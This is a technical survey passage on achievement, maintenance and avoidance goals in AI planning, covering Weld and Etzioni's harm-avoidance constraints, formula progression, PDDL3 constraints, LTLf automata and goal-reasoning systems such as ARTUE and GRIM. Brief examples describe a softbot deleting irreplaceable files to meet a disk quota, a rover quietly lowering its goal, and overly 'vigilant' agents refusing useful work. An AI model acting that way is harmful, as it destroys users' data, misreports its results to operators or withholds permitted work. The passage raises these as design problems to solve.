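An achievement goal is easiest to revise when it is a conjunction. Suppose a rover has to visit a northern and a southern site without letting its charge fall below 20%, and it has enough charge for either trip but not for both. It can give up one of the sites. The two possible revisions are equally small and the goal formulas don't rank the sites, so the programmer has to supply priorities. A goal with only one part, such as reaching a particular site, needs a substitute, perhaps "get close enough to photograph the site". Before revising either kind of goal, the agent should be sure that no permitted plan achieves it. A planner that stops searching too early may miss a long detour,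 and the agent would then give up part of its task unnecessarily.

Relaxing the constraint makes sense if it includes a safety margin. The designer of the battery goal may have chosen 20% to be cautious, and may accept 15% for an important visit. The ban on craters has no such margin. The program therefore has to specify which constraints can be relaxed, and for which goals.

### Weld and Etzioni's planner

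Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, fix these priorities in advance. Their title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a "softbot", or software robot, is told to reduce disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

Their planner accepts two kinds of constraint. With `dont-disturb(C)`, no step of a plan may make the condition *C* false, and the planner rejects any request it can meet only by violating this rule. A ban on deleting files without a backup is a constraint of this kind. With `restore(C)`, a plan may make *C* false for a while, but the planner tries to make it true again by the end, for example by recompressing files after searching through them. If the planner can't both restore *C* and carry out the user's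 request, the request takes priority.

Formally, let *W*₀ be the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after the *j*-th action of the plan.

- A plan satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if every instance of *C* that is true in *W*₀ is also true in every later *W*ⱼ.
- A plan of *n* actions satisfies `restore(C)` if every instance of *C* that is true in *W*₀ is also true in *W*ₙ, except for instances that the user's goal contradicts.

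`dont-disturb(C)` is weaker than □*C* because both definitions protect only what is true at the start. Suppose *C* requires all of a user's files to be private, and one of them is already public. □*C* is already false before the agent acts, whereas `dont-disturb(C)` only forbids the agent from making more files public. Neither kind of constraint requires the agent to fix problems that existed before it started.

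This choice also prevents conflicts between constraints. An agent can obey both `dont-disturb(P)` and `dont-disturb(¬P)` by leaving *P* as it is, but □*P* and □¬*P* can never both be true. Weld and Etzioni write this pair as a single constraint on *P* ∧ ¬*P*, which seems to be a slip. That condition is never true at the start, so under their definition the constraint would forbid nothing.

Whenever the planner considers adding an action to a plan, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint to work out when the effect would violate the constraint. For example, an effect that makes *P* false can violate `dont-disturb(P ∨ Q)` only when *Q* is also false. The planner then has four options.

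| Repair | When the planner can use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | the effect was already true at the start | adds the action |
| Confront | the effect occurs only under some condition | adds the action and a subgoal of making that condition false beforehand |
| Evade | the constraint allows the effect if something else is true | adds the action and a subgoal of making that other thing true |
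| Refuse | always | rejects the action and looks for another |

In the softbot example, the constraint requires every file to either still exist or have a copy on tape. The planner considers deleting `paper.tex`, which has no copy. It can't disavow the deletion, because the file exists at the start, and it can't confront it, because the command deletes the file unconditionally. It has to either evade the harm by archiving the file first or refuse to delete it. Avoidance usually only removes options, but archiving the file adds a step to the plan.

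Disavowal lets the softbot delete temporary files that it created, because those files did not exist at the start. The same rule would not protect files that a user saved after the softbot began work. Weld and Etzioni exclude this case by assuming that the agent is the only cause of change and has complete and correct information about the initial state.

Each check is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraints. The checks' influence on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer branches to explore, but the planner may have to search much deeper for a safe plan and may never stop.

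For `restore`, the planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal and then adds clean-up goals, abandoning any that it can't achieve. If two actions serve the user's goal equally well, the planner may choose one that makes a permanent mess over one that doesn't, because it hasn't yet added the clean-up goals. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, and they point out that most actions in software and kitchens are easy to reverse.

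Neither constraint can express the goal of doing as little damage as possible. An omelette requires breaking some eggs, so a ban on breaking eggs is too strict, but using the whole box would be wasteful. Weld and Etzioni suggest a `min-consume` constraint for such resources, but warn that the planner might have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least.

### Avoidance by doing nothing

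An agent that does nothing satisfies every `dont-disturb` constraint, because only its own actions could break one. A parked rover satisfies □¬(in crater) as long as the ground beneath it doesn't shift. Avoidance goals therefore give an agent no reason to do anything useful, and a designer who tests only for violations would pass a program that never starts.

In a world that changes by itself, an agent can enter a forbidden state by doing nothing. If the rim of a crater is crumbling towards a parked rover, the rover has to move. A lookahead filter can handle this if its model includes the crumbling rim and treats waiting as an action with consequences. It then removes "wait" like any other dangerous action. `dont-disturb` would not make the rover move, because it restricts only what the agent itself brings about.

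Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni call an agent *vigilant* if it prevents a person from harming herself, and they regard the prompt "Do you really want to delete all your files?" as a primitive example. They sketch an extension in which each constraint specifies which agents it applies to. If it is set to `self`, the program checks only its own actions. Setting it to `everyone` makes the program also try to stop other people's violations and tidy up after them.

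They see several problems with their sketch. The program has no information about other people's goals, so it might put away tools that someone is still using. They expect users to find such help extremely annoying. A program with incomplete information might also turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

The formula □¬ψ has the opposite limitation, since any entry into the forbidden state violates it, whatever the cause. Baral and colleagues make a similar point about maintenance. They argue that standard temporal logics can't distinguish an agent that does its best but is sometimes thwarted by its environment from one that doesn't try, because the traces these logics use don't record what caused each change. A rover violates the same formula whether it drives into a crater or a landslide carries it there. A designer may want to treat the two cases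 differently, because the first suggests a fault in the program or its model of the ground, whereas the second may have been unavoidable.

### After the first violation

Once a rover has been in a crater, the goal □¬(in crater) stays false whether the rover climbs out for good, stays at the bottom or climbs out and drives back in. The designer therefore has to decide separately whether the agent drops the goal, limits the damage or carries on as before. Designers who encode a task as a reward face the same decision.

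Dropping the goal makes sense if violating it once makes it pointless. An assistant helping to plan a surprise party for Anna must keep it secret from her, but once she knows, the assistant has no reason to hide the invitations. But if the rover dropped its goal of avoiding the crater after driving in once, it would be free to drive in again the next day.

Continuing to apply the constraint after the agent has entered a forbidden state can trap it there. Suppose the rover needs three steps to climb out of the crater. Every action leaves it in the crater one step later, so the lookahead filter removes them all, including the first step of the climb. Suspending the constraint while the rover is in the crater would let it move, but it would still have no goal that made it leave.

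If the rover enters a crater, limiting the damage works best. The program suspends the constraint, adopts the achievement goal of being outside the crater, and enforces the constraint again once the rover is out. The avoidance goal then has a recovery goal, as a maintenance goal does. Some violations can't be reversed. If the softbot deletes the only copy of a file because its record of the backups was wrong, it can only protect the other files.

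`dont-disturb` already works this way for files because it applies to each file separately. After the accidental deletion, the constraint still covers every other file, and when the next command arrives, the planner treats the missing file as part of the initial situation. The constraint works less well for a rover that receives a new command while in a crater. Because the condition "not in this crater" is false at the start, the constraint lets the rover climb out, but it also permits a plan that later takes a short cut back through the crater. The ban applies again only when the rover receives a command while outside the crater.

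## How do planners handle goals about a whole course of events?

A classical planner checks its goal only in the last state of a plan, so it can't tell a route round a crater from a route through it. To rule out the route through the crater, it needs a *temporally extended goal*, which is a condition on the whole trace. In *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals*, Bacchus and Kabanza (1998) wrote such goals in temporal logic and planned for them with *formula progression*. Each time the planner adds an action to a candidate plan, it rewrites the goal formula to cover only what the rest of the trace must satisfy.

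### Rewriting the goal at each step

The rewriting splits each operator into a part about the present state and a part about the future. ◇φ holds if φ holds now or ◇φ holds from the next state on, and □φ holds if φ holds now and □φ holds from the next state on. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules in a form suited to plans that end. If φ and ψ are conditions on a single state, the rules reduce to these cases.

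| Goal | Present state | Goal for the rest of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| ◇φ | φ holds | true |
| ◇φ | φ fails | ◇φ |
| □φ | φ holds | □φ |
| □φ | φ fails | false |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds | true |
| φ U ψ | φ holds, ψ fails | φ U ψ |
| φ U ψ | both fail | false |

Suppose a planner is considering a three-move plan that takes the rover from base to the plain, on to the site and back to the plain. The last three columns show what remains of each goal after the planner processes each state.

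| State | Location | Battery | ◇(at site) | □(battery ≥ 20%) | (battery ≥ 50%) U (at site) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₀ | base | 90% | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| *s*₁ | plain | 60% | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| *s*₂ | site | 35% | true | unchanged | true |
| *s*₃ | plain | 22% | true | unchanged | true |

At *s*₂ the achievement goal becomes "true", and the planner has nothing more to check for it. This corresponds to an agent dropping a goal. The maintenance goal never becomes "true", however long the rover keeps its charge up. If the third move had used 20 percentage points instead of 13, the maintenance goal would have become "false" at *s*₃, and the planner would have discarded this plan and every longer plan that begins the same way.

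When the plan ends, no states remain in which φ could come true or fail, so an outstanding ◇φ (φ must eventually hold) counts as a failure and an outstanding □φ (φ must always hold) counts as a success. A plan therefore meets a maintenance goal if it ends before breaking the condition.

Progression is comparable to dropping a goal only when the goal has succeeded. A BDI agent may also drop a goal because it is impossible or because the reason for it has gone, and progression has no rule for either case. When progression gives "false", the planner keeps the goal and can go back and try another plan, because the rover hasn't moved yet.

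Some goals temporarily add another goal when an event occurs. For example, the rule □(*collects sample* → ◇(at base)) means that whenever the rover collects a sample, it must later be at base. If the rover collects a sample on the plain, the remaining goal is the original rule plus ◇(at base). The added goal disappears when the rover returns to base, but the rule remains. Maintenance goals in BDI agents create and discard recovery goals in much the same way.

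Like the lookahead filter in agent languages, progression removes plans that break a maintenance or avoidance goal but does not guide the planner towards an achievement goal. To find the site, the planner also needs a heuristic, such as an estimate of the remaining distance.

### Trajectory constraints in PDDL3

Planning competitions use a standard input language, PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). Its designers added constraints on the whole trace for the fifth International Planning Competition in 2006, and Gerevini and Long (2006) describe them in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*. The first version, PDDL3.0, allows only a fixed list of temporal operators, which modellers can't nest. The language doesn't label these operators by goal type, but most of them fit one type easily.

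| Constraint | Requirement | Goal type |
|---|---|---|
| `at end φ` | φ holds in the last state | achievement, at a fixed moment |
| `sometime φ` | φ holds in at least one state | achievement |
| `within t φ` | φ holds in some state no later than time *t* | achievement with a deadline |
| `sometime-after φ ψ` | whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later | achievement, renewed by each trigger |
| `always φ` | φ holds in every state | maintenance |
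| `hold-during t₁ t₂ φ` | φ holds throughout the period | maintenance for a period |
| `hold-after t φ` | φ holds after time *t* | maintenance from a given time |
| `always-within t φ ψ` | whenever φ holds, ψ holds within *t* time units | reactive maintenance with a deadline, if φ is a failure and ψ its repair |
| `at-most-once φ` | φ holds during at most one unbroken stretch | avoidance of a second stretch |
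| `sometime-before φ ψ` | if φ ever holds, ψ held in an earlier state | avoidance of φ until ψ has held |

PDDL3 has no separate operator for plain avoidance, so the crater rule is written as `always` applied to "not in a crater". The `sometime-before` constraint fits the rule that the personal assistant must not book travel before the budget is approved. Unlike the "until" formula for that rule, it doesn't require that the budget ever be approved.

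In one of Gerevini and Long's examples, `always-within` requires a rover to be at the recharging point within 10 time units whenever its battery energy is below 5 units. This doesn't require the rover to recharge once it arrives. They suggest a further operator, `always-until`, to keep it there until its battery is charged.

Later work often uses only part of the list. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) and *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on planning problems in plain English, both cover `always`, `sometime`, `at-most-once`, `sometime-before` and `sometime-after`, none of which involves clock time.

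### Preferences and penalties

In PDDL3, a plan must satisfy every *hard constraint* to be valid. It can violate a *soft constraint*, or preference, and still be valid, but each preference it violates adds a penalty to the metric used to compare plans.

Suppose the rover has preferences for keeping its charge at 20% or more (weight 10), visiting a second site (weight 5) and finishing at base (weight 1). A plan that lets the charge fall below 20% and ends away from base has a penalty of 11. A plan that skips the second site and ends away from base has a penalty of 6, so the planner should choose it.

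These weights are hard to set when one preference must always come before a cost with no upper limit, such as the length of the plan. Gerevini and Long's solution is to minimise

(number of violations) + 1 − 1/(total time).

For plans that last at least one time unit, the terms after the violation count add up to a value between 0 and 1. A single violation therefore outweighs any saving in time, and time matters only when comparing plans with the same number of violations.

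PDDL3.0 does not measure how badly a plan violates a preference. If a rover should preferably keep its battery at 20% charge or more, a minute below that level incurs the same penalty as a whole mission below it. Modellers can partly get round this by attaching the preference to an action, because PDDL3.0 then counts a violation each time the plan uses the action without satisfying the preference. If the preference is attached to driving, each drive that begins below 20% counts as a violation, but hours spent parked below 20% do not.

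A modeller can also approximate "as much as possible" with several all-or-nothing preferences. In a competition problem about buying goods and storing them in a depot, three preferences have weights 12, 10 and 8. Storing none of a product violates all three, for a penalty of 30. Storing one, two or three units violates only one preference, for a penalty of 12, 10 or 8 respectively, and storing four incurs no penalty.

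### Partial credit for maintenance

Gerevini and Long suggest that a later version of PDDL could measure how long a plan violates a condition. Haddawy and Hanks (1998) had already described a way to do this in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, which scores a maintenance goal by how long the plan keeps the condition true. By contrast, they found that 55 of 67 papers on planning algorithms from three conferences in the 1990s judged a plan only by whether its goal held at the end.

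Their maintenance goals have the form maintain-over(φ, *t*_b, *t*_e), where *t*_b and *t*_e are the beginning and end of the period. They divide the period into stretches during which the relevant variable keeps the same value. If the *k*-th stretch has value *a*ₖ and lasts for a time *d*ₖ, the utility of the outcome is

*U* = *u*(*a*₁, *d*₁) + *u*(*a*₂, *d*₂) + … + *u*(*a*ₙ, *d*ₙ).

They scale *u* to be 1 for a whole period at the best value and 0 for a whole period at the worst. The person whose preferences *u* represents has to supply the rest of the function.

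The choice of *u* makes a large difference. Suppose a rover should keep its charge at 20% or more for ten hours, and time below 20% scores nothing. The table compares the plain formula with two possible choices of *u*, *d*/10 and (*d*/10)², where *d* is the length in hours of a stretch at 20% or more.

| What happens over ten hours | □(battery ≥ 20%) | *u* = *d*/10 | *u* = (*d*/10)² |
|---|---|---|---|
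| no lapse | satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| a half-hour lapse at the end | violated | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| a half-hour lapse in the middle | violated | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| a five-hour lapse at the end | violated | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The linear function suits a rover that does equally useful work in every hour that its battery is charged. The squared function suits an instrument that needs long uninterrupted measurements, where a break in the middle is almost as bad as losing half the day.

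Haddawy and Hanks can add up the stretches this way only by assuming the value of one stretch does not depend on what happens in the others. This assumption is often false. If a freezer must stay below −18 °C and warms up for a day, the food is spoilt, so keeping the freezer cold for the rest of the month is worth little. The same goes for a rover that falls into a crater it can't leave. A hard constraint describes these cases better.

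Scores also let a planner compare plans with uncertain results, even before the plans are complete. Suppose plan A has at least a 90% chance of keeping the battery above the limit for eight of the ten hours. Under the linear function, its expected utility is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Suppose plan B has at least an 80% chance of leaving the battery below the limit for five hours or more. Even if everything else goes perfectly, its expected utility under the same function is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. The planner can discard plan B without working out its remaining details. Haddawy and Hanks derive general conditions for such comparisons.

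### "Always eventually" on a finite trace

PDDL3 applies its operators to finite traces, whereas LTL was originally a logic of infinite ones. For years many planning researchers moved between the two with little comment. De Giacomo and Vardi examined the differences in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). Their finite-trace logic, LTLf, has the same formulas as LTL, but "eventually" means at some state up to the last, and "always" means at every state up to the last.

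Plain achievement and maintenance goals keep their intuitive meanings on finite traces, but reactive maintenance goals don't. Reactive maintenance is written □◇φ, which requires φ to hold infinitely often on an infinite trace but requires only that φ hold in the last state of a finite one.

1. Suppose □◇φ is true. Then ◇φ holds in every state, including the last. No state comes after the last one, so φ itself must hold there.
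2. Suppose φ holds in the last state. From any state on the trace, the last state is still to come or is already the present one. So ◇φ holds in every state, and □◇φ is true.

The formula ◇□φ, "eventually always φ", also reduces to the condition that φ holds in the last state. If φ holds from some state to the end, it holds in the last state, and if it holds in the last state, it holds from that state to the end.

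For a finite plan, the rule "restore the battery whenever it runs low", written □(¬φ → ◇φ), therefore requires only that φ hold in the final state, as a classical goal would. The rover could stay at 5% charge until the final step and recharge then. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that a response rule with a separate trigger, □(ψ → ◇φ), remains useful on finite traces. A deadline also still limits how long the rover can wait to recharge, which is a good reason to write a battery rule with `always-within`.

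Gerevini and Long's suggested translation of the PDDL3 constraint `hold-after t φ` is weaker than the meaning they give it. They describe it as requiring φ to be true after time *t*, but suggest expressing it with a dummy condition *d* that is true from time *t* onwards and the constraint `sometime-after d φ`. If the plan runs past time *t*, *d* is true in the last state, so φ must hold there. That also satisfies the constraint at every earlier state, so φ can be false from time *t* until just before the end. Applying `always` to "if *d* then φ" would give the meaning they describe, and they use this method for `hold-during`.

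### What a plan promises after its last step

On a finite trace, □(battery ≥ 20%) requires nothing after the last state. The three-move plan above satisfies it but leaves the rover on the plain with 22% charge, and another move or two might bring the charge below 20%.

The simplest remedy is to add a final-state goal. If the plan must also end with the rover on its charger, the next plan starts from a safe position. In general, the plan should end in a state from which the agent can keep the condition true, and the backward search that finds dangerous states near a crater can also find these states. Another program must still make the next plan in time.

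Another approach is to assume that the final state lasts forever. Then any plan that satisfies □φ up to its last state also satisfies it afterwards. This works for a rule such as "the door is locked" if nobody else can unlock the door, but not for a rule about a rover's battery level, because the battery keeps draining after the rover parks. The assumption doesn't help with □◇φ either, because it reduces the goal to ending in a state where φ holds.

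A plan that must maintain something forever needs a loop, for example to patrol, return to base, recharge and start again. Such a plan produces an infinite trace, and planning for goals about infinite traces usually requires automata that are much harder to construct than those for finite traces. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by translating LTL into LTLf+, a logic that can express everything LTL can about infinite traces but relies mostly on automata for finite ones. Constructing the automaton from the formula is still doubly exponential in the worst case, as it is without the translation.

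### From formula to automaton

A planner can prepare for every possible rewriting of a goal before the search, instead of rewriting the goal during it. It translates the formula into a *deterministic finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the trace one state at a time. The trace satisfies the formula if the automaton ends in an *accepting* state. Two automaton states are enough for each of the basic goals.

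| Goal | Where the automaton starts | When it moves |
|---|---|---|
| ◇φ | not accepting | to accepting when φ first holds, permanently |
| □φ | accepting | to not accepting when φ first fails, permanently |
| □◇φ | not accepting | to accepting whenever φ holds, and back whenever φ fails |

Once the automaton for an achievement goal accepts, it keeps accepting whatever actions follow, unlike the automata for maintenance and avoidance goals. The plan may stop while the □φ automaton is in its accepting state, but any further action could take the automaton out of that state.

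An ordinary planner can use these automata if a compiler adds them to the planning problem. Each automaton's current state becomes part of the world state and is updated by each action, and the goal requires every automaton to be in an accepting state when the plan ends. The planner can then search without any special code for temporal logic.

Zaman and Neary developed a compiler of this kind for robots whose planners generate grasps and paths during the search. Their automata check the state after an action, but the planner has to choose the action beforehand, so the compiler converts each check into an equivalent condition on the state before the action. Every plan starts with a token called `Valid` and must still have it at the end to satisfy the goal. An action that irreparably violates a constraint deletes the token, and no action can restore it. The model still allows a robot to drive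 into a crater, but the goal is then unreachable, and standard search heuristics detect the dead end. The planner can thus avoid working out the detailed geometry of forbidden plans. Zaman and Neary demonstrated the method in three robotics environments.

The main drawback is the size of the automaton, which can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. For a formula of length *n*, the size can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion when *n* is 5. De Giacomo and colleagues report that such growth is rare in practice.

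Deciding whether any finite trace satisfies an LTLf formula is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the formula, but all known methods can take exponential time. De Giacomo and Vardi prove hardness by writing a classical planning problem as a formula, with parts for the starting state and the actions, and ◇φ ("eventually φ") for the goal. "Eventually" is enough for a final-state goal because the planner can end the plan as soon as φ holds. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) notes that the problem becomes NP-complete if the traces have a bounded length. A solution is then short enough to check quickly, though finding one can still be hard.

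Constraints were also difficult for the language models of 2025. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, added one-sentence constraints to four planning datasets and tested four reasoning models. In some tests the models wrote a plan, and in others they translated the problem into a formal language so that a solver could find one. The added sentence consistently halved performance, though later models may do better.

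### Strategies for an uncooperative environment

A fixed sequence of actions is not enough when the environment can respond in different ways. In *synthesis*, a program looks for a strategy that chooses each action based on what has happened so far and satisfies the goal whatever the environment does. The usual method treats the goal's automaton as a game in which the agent tries to reach an accepting state and the environment tries to prevent it. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015) proved in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTLf, so every general method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

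The agent wins the game once the trace so far satisfies the formula. A rover that starts outside the crater therefore wins the game for □¬(in crater) in the first state, but if it keeps moving, that win doesn't guarantee that it will stay out of the crater. For the avoidance goal to constrain the rover's behaviour, a designer has to combine it with a goal that takes time to achieve. With □¬(in crater) ∧ ◇(at site), the rover wins only when it reaches the site without having entered the crater.

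Solvers continue to improve despite the problem's worst-case difficulty. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) introduces a tool that splits a large formula into parts and combines their solutions. The tool outperformed four leading tools on 3,380 problems, but 3,200 of these were random formulas, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would perform on goals that people would write for a robot.

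De Giacomo and colleagues study an agent that receives new goals while carrying out a strategy. The agent must satisfy the old goal counting from the start of the run, and the new goal counting from when it arrives. If the rover was originally asked to visit two sites and has already visited one, it shouldn't have to go there again because someone has asked for a photograph.

One solution is to use progression, which rewrites the old goal to account for what has happened so far. The planner then adds the new goal and solves the combined problem. The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original, but De Giacomo and colleagues prove that its smallest automaton is never larger than the original's. A faster program can therefore keep the old automaton, track its current state, and build an automaton only for the new goal. They compared this program with one that rebuilds everything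 from the rewritten formulas, giving each an hour per problem. In one set of problems the agent looks after plants that need watering or rain to stay alive, and in another it operates a binary counter.

| Problem | Goals added, stored automata | Goals added, rebuilt automata | Average time per goal, stored | Average time per goal, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plant | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 9 s | 155 s |
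| 10 plants | 15 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 42 s | 237 s |
| 8-bit counter | 19 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 15 s | 41 s |
| 9-bit counter | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | – | – |

Storing the automata helped a great deal on most problems, but one extra bit in the counter was enough to defeat both programs.

The paper's definition and its algorithm differ on how long an old maintenance goal lasts. Under the definition, each goal succeeds separately if some initial part of the run satisfies it. Taken literally, this means that a rover that has so far stayed out of craters has already met its avoidance goal and may cross a crater to reach a new site. The stricter algorithm requires all the automata to be in accepting states at the same moment, so the avoidance goal stays in force until the rover has finished its new task. This is surely what the person who set the goal wanted.

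The algorithm detects when no strategy can satisfy all the goals together. De Giacomo and colleagues leave to future work whether the agent should then refuse the new goal or drop an old one.

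## How do goal-reasoning systems create, revise and retire goals?

The agent in the experiments by De Giacomo and colleagues took on new goals during a run, but each came from outside the agent. A *goal-reasoning* system can also create goals itself, and can revise or abandon the goals it already has. Aha (2018) surveys such systems in *Goal Reasoning* and describes them as useful only when the operator is out of reach at least some of the time and the designer cannot specify in advance which goal suits every situation. If the designer could, the system would only have to look up its goal. An underwater vehicle that may be out of contact for weeks meets both conditions.

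### Goal-driven autonomy

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced *goal-driven autonomy*, a loop for goal-reasoning systems. The planner returns a plan together with *expectations* of what should be true after each action. While the agent carries out the plan, a controller compares these expectations with what the agent observes. If they differ, the controller looks for an explanation, decides whether the explanation calls for a new goal, and chooses which pending goal to give the planner.

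Molineaux and colleagues built an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) around this loop and tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a US Navy training simulator. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) summarises one scenario, in which a ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm arises. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes ARTUE's components, which would handle the storm roughly as follows.

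1. **Expectation.** The planner predicts the state of the ship and its surroundings after each action.
2. **Discrepancy.** ARTUE compares the expected facts with the observed ones and finds signs of a storm that it did not expect.
3. **Explanation.** It searches for assumptions that would account for these signs, such as an approaching storm.
4. **New goal.** Hand-written rules, called *principles*, link the explanation to the goal `sheltered(ship1)` and give this goal an intensity, which represents its importance.
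5. **Goal management.** The new goal joins the cargo goal in the set of pending goals. ARTUE ranks the two by intensity and sends the ship to shelter first.

The shelter goal displaces the cargo goal but does not remove it, so the ship can go back to its delivery after the storm.

ARTUE also faced two submarine scenarios. In Scouting, it starts by identifying nearby ships. When an unseen submarine attacks, ARTUE adds the goal of identifying and destroying it. In SubHunt, it has to destroy a submarine while clearing the mines the submarine lays. Molineaux and colleagues compared ARTUE with systems including PLAN1, which plans once, and REPLAN, which makes new plans but only for the original goal. They concluded that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components was necessary.

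Goal-driven autonomy doesn't specify how an agent recognises that a goal is satisfied or obsolete. The goal manager may add, change or delete pending goals, but the designer has to supply the rules for doing so.

### A retreat that outlasts its goal

Aha's group later installed an adapted version of ARTUE on a small underwater vehicle. The vehicle's goals were to reach a starting point, survey an area and return to its launch point. During the survey it met a simulated surface vessel that always made engine noise. Sometimes the vessel also sent out sonar pings, a sign that it was hunting the underwater vehicle.

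The agent treated both engine noise and pings as discrepancies but explained them differently. It concluded from the noise alone that another vessel was nearby, and created no new goal. When it detected pings, it concluded that the vessel was hostile and created a high-priority goal of reaching a safe point. The explanation step therefore lets an agent notice something unexpected without changing what it is doing.

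The agent responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in Chesapeake Bay, three with a hostile vessel and three with a neutral one. The bay trials showed that the loop can run on a vehicle's limited hardware. They are weaker evidence that it can cope with surprises, because the designers had specified in advance that the vehicle should retreat from pings.

Aha illustrates a trial in which the vehicle reached the safe point and circled there until a hostile vessel left. The formula ◇(at safe point) was true as soon as the vehicle arrived, but the vehicle resumed its survey only when the pings stopped and the agent concluded that the hostile vessel had gone.

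### The goal life cycle

Goal-driven autonomy has no explicit procedure for suspending a goal, or for revising one whose plan can't be executed. In 2014 Roberts and colleagues introduced a more detailed *goal life cycle* to fill these gaps. It pairs each goal with a set of constraints and adds detail to the pair at each stage.

Aha illustrates it with GRIM, a program that controls two vehicles after a simulated disaster. The vehicles have to survey an airport and two office buildings to find an important person.

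| Stage | What the system does | Example in GRIM |
|---|---|---|
| Formulate | creates the goal and its initial constraints | limits how much uncertainty may remain about the airport at each time |
| Select | chooses a goal that it has the resources to pursue | chooses the airport survey |
| Expand | generates possible plans, with expectations for each | considers one or two vehicles, at normal or high speed |
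| Commit | picks one of the plans | picks one of these options |
| Dispatch | starts the plan and sets criteria for judging it | sets an expected rate of progress and a worst-case limit |
| Evaluate | judges the execution if it departs from the expectations | checks the survey when progress reaches the worst-case limit |

After evaluation, GRIM drops the goal as completed if the survey meets its completion criteria, or as failed if the survey violates the goal's own constraints, such as the deadline. If the survey is only behind the plan's worst-case limit, GRIM keeps the goal and tries to resolve the problem by adjusting the current plan or returning to an earlier stage to generate new ones. The life cycle also allows a system to defer a goal. In simulated trials, GRIM completed more goals with these ways of resolving problems than without them.

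GRIM estimates the remaining uncertainty from the length of the search path the vehicles have not yet travelled. It therefore treats the survey as complete when they reach the end of the path, even if their sensors missed part of the airport. This makes the survey goal similar to a perform goal. Aha suggests tracking the area the sensors have covered, which would bring the completion test closer to what the operator wants to know.

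An obsolete goal is harder to classify. Suppose a rescue team finds the missing person while the vehicles are still surveying the airport. The survey has neither succeeded nor failed, but there is no longer any reason to finish it. An open-minded BDI agent would drop the goal for that reason, but Aha mentions only completion and failure as reasons to drop a goal in the life cycle.

An agent can also lose a displaced goal if it doesn't store it to return to later. Aha acknowledges that his group's implementations assumed a single goal node. He wants future versions to compare several, without necessarily discarding those they don't select immediately.

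### Goal transformations in MIDCA

*MIDCA* (Cox, Alavi and colleagues, 2016) presents an architecture with two cycles. According to Aha, the cognitive cycle generates goals, and the metacognitive cycle, which reasons about the agent's own reasoning, changes them. *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta, 2017) describes both generating and changing goals as *goal transformations*.

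In Cox's notation, a function β takes the current state *s* and goal *g* and returns a goal *g*′, which may be the same as before:

β(*s*, *g*) = *g*′.

The agent chooses from a set of transformations, Δ. These include leaving the goal alone, deleting it and replacing it with a subgoal. If the agent applies δ₁ first, then δ₂ and so on, the result is

δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(*g*)) …) = *g*′.

A rover may start with the goal of reaching a site by noon. After a delay, it changes the goal to reaching the site today. It then finds the road blocked and changes the goal to getting close enough to photograph the site today. The rover can satisfy this last goal without doing what its operator asked. To report the result accurately, it needs a record of the original goal and both changes, because the final goal alone doesn't show that the rover has lowered its target.

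Deletion creates a similar problem. Like DROP in the 2008 construct, it has the same result whatever the reason, so the rover also has to record the reason.

An agent that monitors only its plan may not notice that its operator has lost interest in the goal, since the plan can still be going well. It could notice if it also monitored the reason for the goal. Dannenhauer and Cox have studied "rationale-based" perceptual monitors. Roberts (2018), in *Special issue on goal reasoning*, introduces their work as examining how planning, interpretation and goals are related.

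### Standing conditions outside the goal list

Aha's survey focuses on unconditional goals to reach specific belief states and leaves other goal types to future research. The systems he describes still keep conditions true and avoid dangers, but they usually store the conditions outside the list of goals.

| Where the condition is stored | Example | What happens when it is threatened or violated |
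|---|---|---|
| Expectations of the current plan | the vehicle's predicted position | the agent looks for an explanation |
| Rules for creating goals | take shelter from storms | the agent adopts an achievement goal |
| Standing desires | stay safe | the agent may choose a different goal |
| Vehicle controller | do not collide | the vehicle changes its path, and the goals stay the same |

The tactical battle manager, a program that flies simulated drones as wingmen for a human pilot, has a fixed set of desires. Each desire is a function that scores the current situation from 0 to 1, and a goal is a list of preferred scores, one for each desire. The program changes its goal when it achieves the current one, predicts failure, finds a better target or receives an order from the pilot. Its desires don't change, so the desire to stay safe works like a maintenance goal that can be met to different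 degrees.

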